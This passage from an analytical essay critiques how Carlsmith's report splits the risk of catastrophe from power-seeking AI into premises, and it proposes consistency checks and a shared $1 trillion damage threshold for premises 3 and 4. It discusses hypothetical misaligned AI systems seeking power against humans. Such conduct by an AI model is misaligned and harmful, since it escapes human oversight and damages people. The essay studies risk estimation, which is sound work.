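When a group can't agree on a definition, it can ask everyone for probabilities on both readings. Suppose a forecaster gives premise 3 a probability of 0.6 if any misaligned power-seeking counts and 0.3 if only serious power-seeking counts. She then gives premise 4 a probability of 0.5 on the first assumption and 0.7 on the second:

Any power-seeking: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

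Serious power-seeking only: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

The first product can't be smaller than the second, because it includes every case the second does. If she had answered 0.3 instead of 0.5, the first product would be 0.18, which is below the second, and she would know she had made a mistake.

Her actual answers are consistent, but she may not have noticed that they imply premise 4 would be true in 30% of the cases in which premise 3 holds only on the weak reading. Those cases have a probability of 0.3, and they account for the difference of 0.09. If she doesn't believe that mild power-seeking would do $1 trillion of damage that often, she has to change one of her answers.

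These questions also give a value for r, here 0.5, which shows whether the definition is worth arguing about. Nothing else on this list measures r directly. The drawback is that the number of answers needed doubles with each premise. Two readings of premise 1 require two answers, and two readings of premise 2, each given both readings of premise 1, require four. Premise 6 requires 64, so the whole chain requires 126 answers instead of six. Open Philanthropy could reasonably have asked for both readings of "PS-misaligned" in premises 3 and 4, but not for both readings of every premise.

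### Merging premises

A forecaster can also remove a boundary by merging the premises on either side of it. She could skip premise 3 and estimate the probability that APS systems will do more than $1 trillion of damage through misaligned power-seeking, given strong incentives to build them. Carlsmith's credences imply that this probability is at least 26%. The merged estimate also covers cases his premises leave out, such as a careless company that deploys a dangerous system even though a safe one would have been no harder to build.

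Merging premises can hide how many separate things have to happen, as Carlsmith warned. The merged answer also doesn't show whether the danger comes mainly from the difficulty of alignment or from what people do with misaligned systems. Premises 4 and 5 are better candidates for merging, since Garfinkel found them hard to judge separately.

A person who answers a merged question by privately multiplying two numbers can still make the same slip, and nobody else will be able to find it.

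### Estimating the conclusion directly

The last remedy is to estimate the conclusion's probability directly and compare it with the product of the premises' probabilities. The forecaster should make the direct estimate before she works through the premises, or the product may influence it. She should also word the conclusion to match what the premises measure, since "permanent human disempowerment by 2070" does not.

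A gap between the two figures, like the one that surprised Garfinkel, shows that something is wrong but doesn't identify the error. A match doesn't prove much either, because two errors can cancel and people tend to adjust one number toward the other.

Direct estimation does have the advantage that an estimate with an earlier deadline can supply the lower bound that the premises lack. A catastrophe by 2040 is also a catastrophe by 2070, so if a forecaster's premises give 5% for 2070 but she would put the risk by 2040 at 7%, at least one of those numbers has to change.

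### Premises 3 and 4 with one threshold

One way to close the gap in severity between premises 3 and 4 is to define serious power-seeking once and use the definition in both:

- **Serious power-seeking:** misaligned power-seeking by one or more APS systems that together causes more than $1 trillion of damage (2021 dollars). Damage means the destruction or disruption of things people already have.
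- **Premise 3:** It will be much harder to develop APS systems that would not lead to serious power-seeking if widely used than to develop APS systems that would, but that are still at least superficially attractive to use.
- **Premise 4:** Given premises 1 to 3, people will use APS systems, and serious power-seeking will result.

The threshold applies to the combined damage, so 10,000 systems that each do $100 million in damage still count. A few robotic police officers that pin down the wrong people no longer affect premise 3. Regulation that makes doubtful systems unattractive counts under premise 3, and efforts to limit the damage once systems are in use count under premise 4.

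The new wording also has drawbacks. It excludes AI systems that outgrow humanity without destroying anything, which would need a separate estimate. It makes premise 3 harder to judge, because the forecaster now has to imagine how much damage widespread use would do. It also leaves the phrase "much harder" as vague as before.

Carlsmith's credences don't carry over automatically. Suppose premise 3 holds on the new wording in 80% of the cases in which it holds on the old one, and that premise 4 requires the new version. The right numbers then depend on what his 40% and 65% meant:

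| What the 40% counted | What the 65% assumed | New premise 3 | New premise 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any power-seeking | Any power-seeking | 32% | 81% | 5.1% |
| Any power-seeking | Serious power-seeking | 32% | 65% | 4.1% |
| Serious power-seeking | Any power-seeking | 40% | 81% | 6.4% |
| Serious power-seeking | Serious power-seeking | 40% | 65% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's stated definition fits the first two rows, since it counts any misaligned power-seeking, and there is some evidence for the first row. He doubts premise 4 partly because the systems' capabilities and time horizons might be limited, which would reduce the damage. When he discusses how failures might grow, he also considers systems that remain practically PS-misaligned even though people have removed their tendency to harm humans directly. He therefore had at least some milder cases in mind after premise 3, but it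 is unclear from the report how much weight he gave them when he chose 65%.
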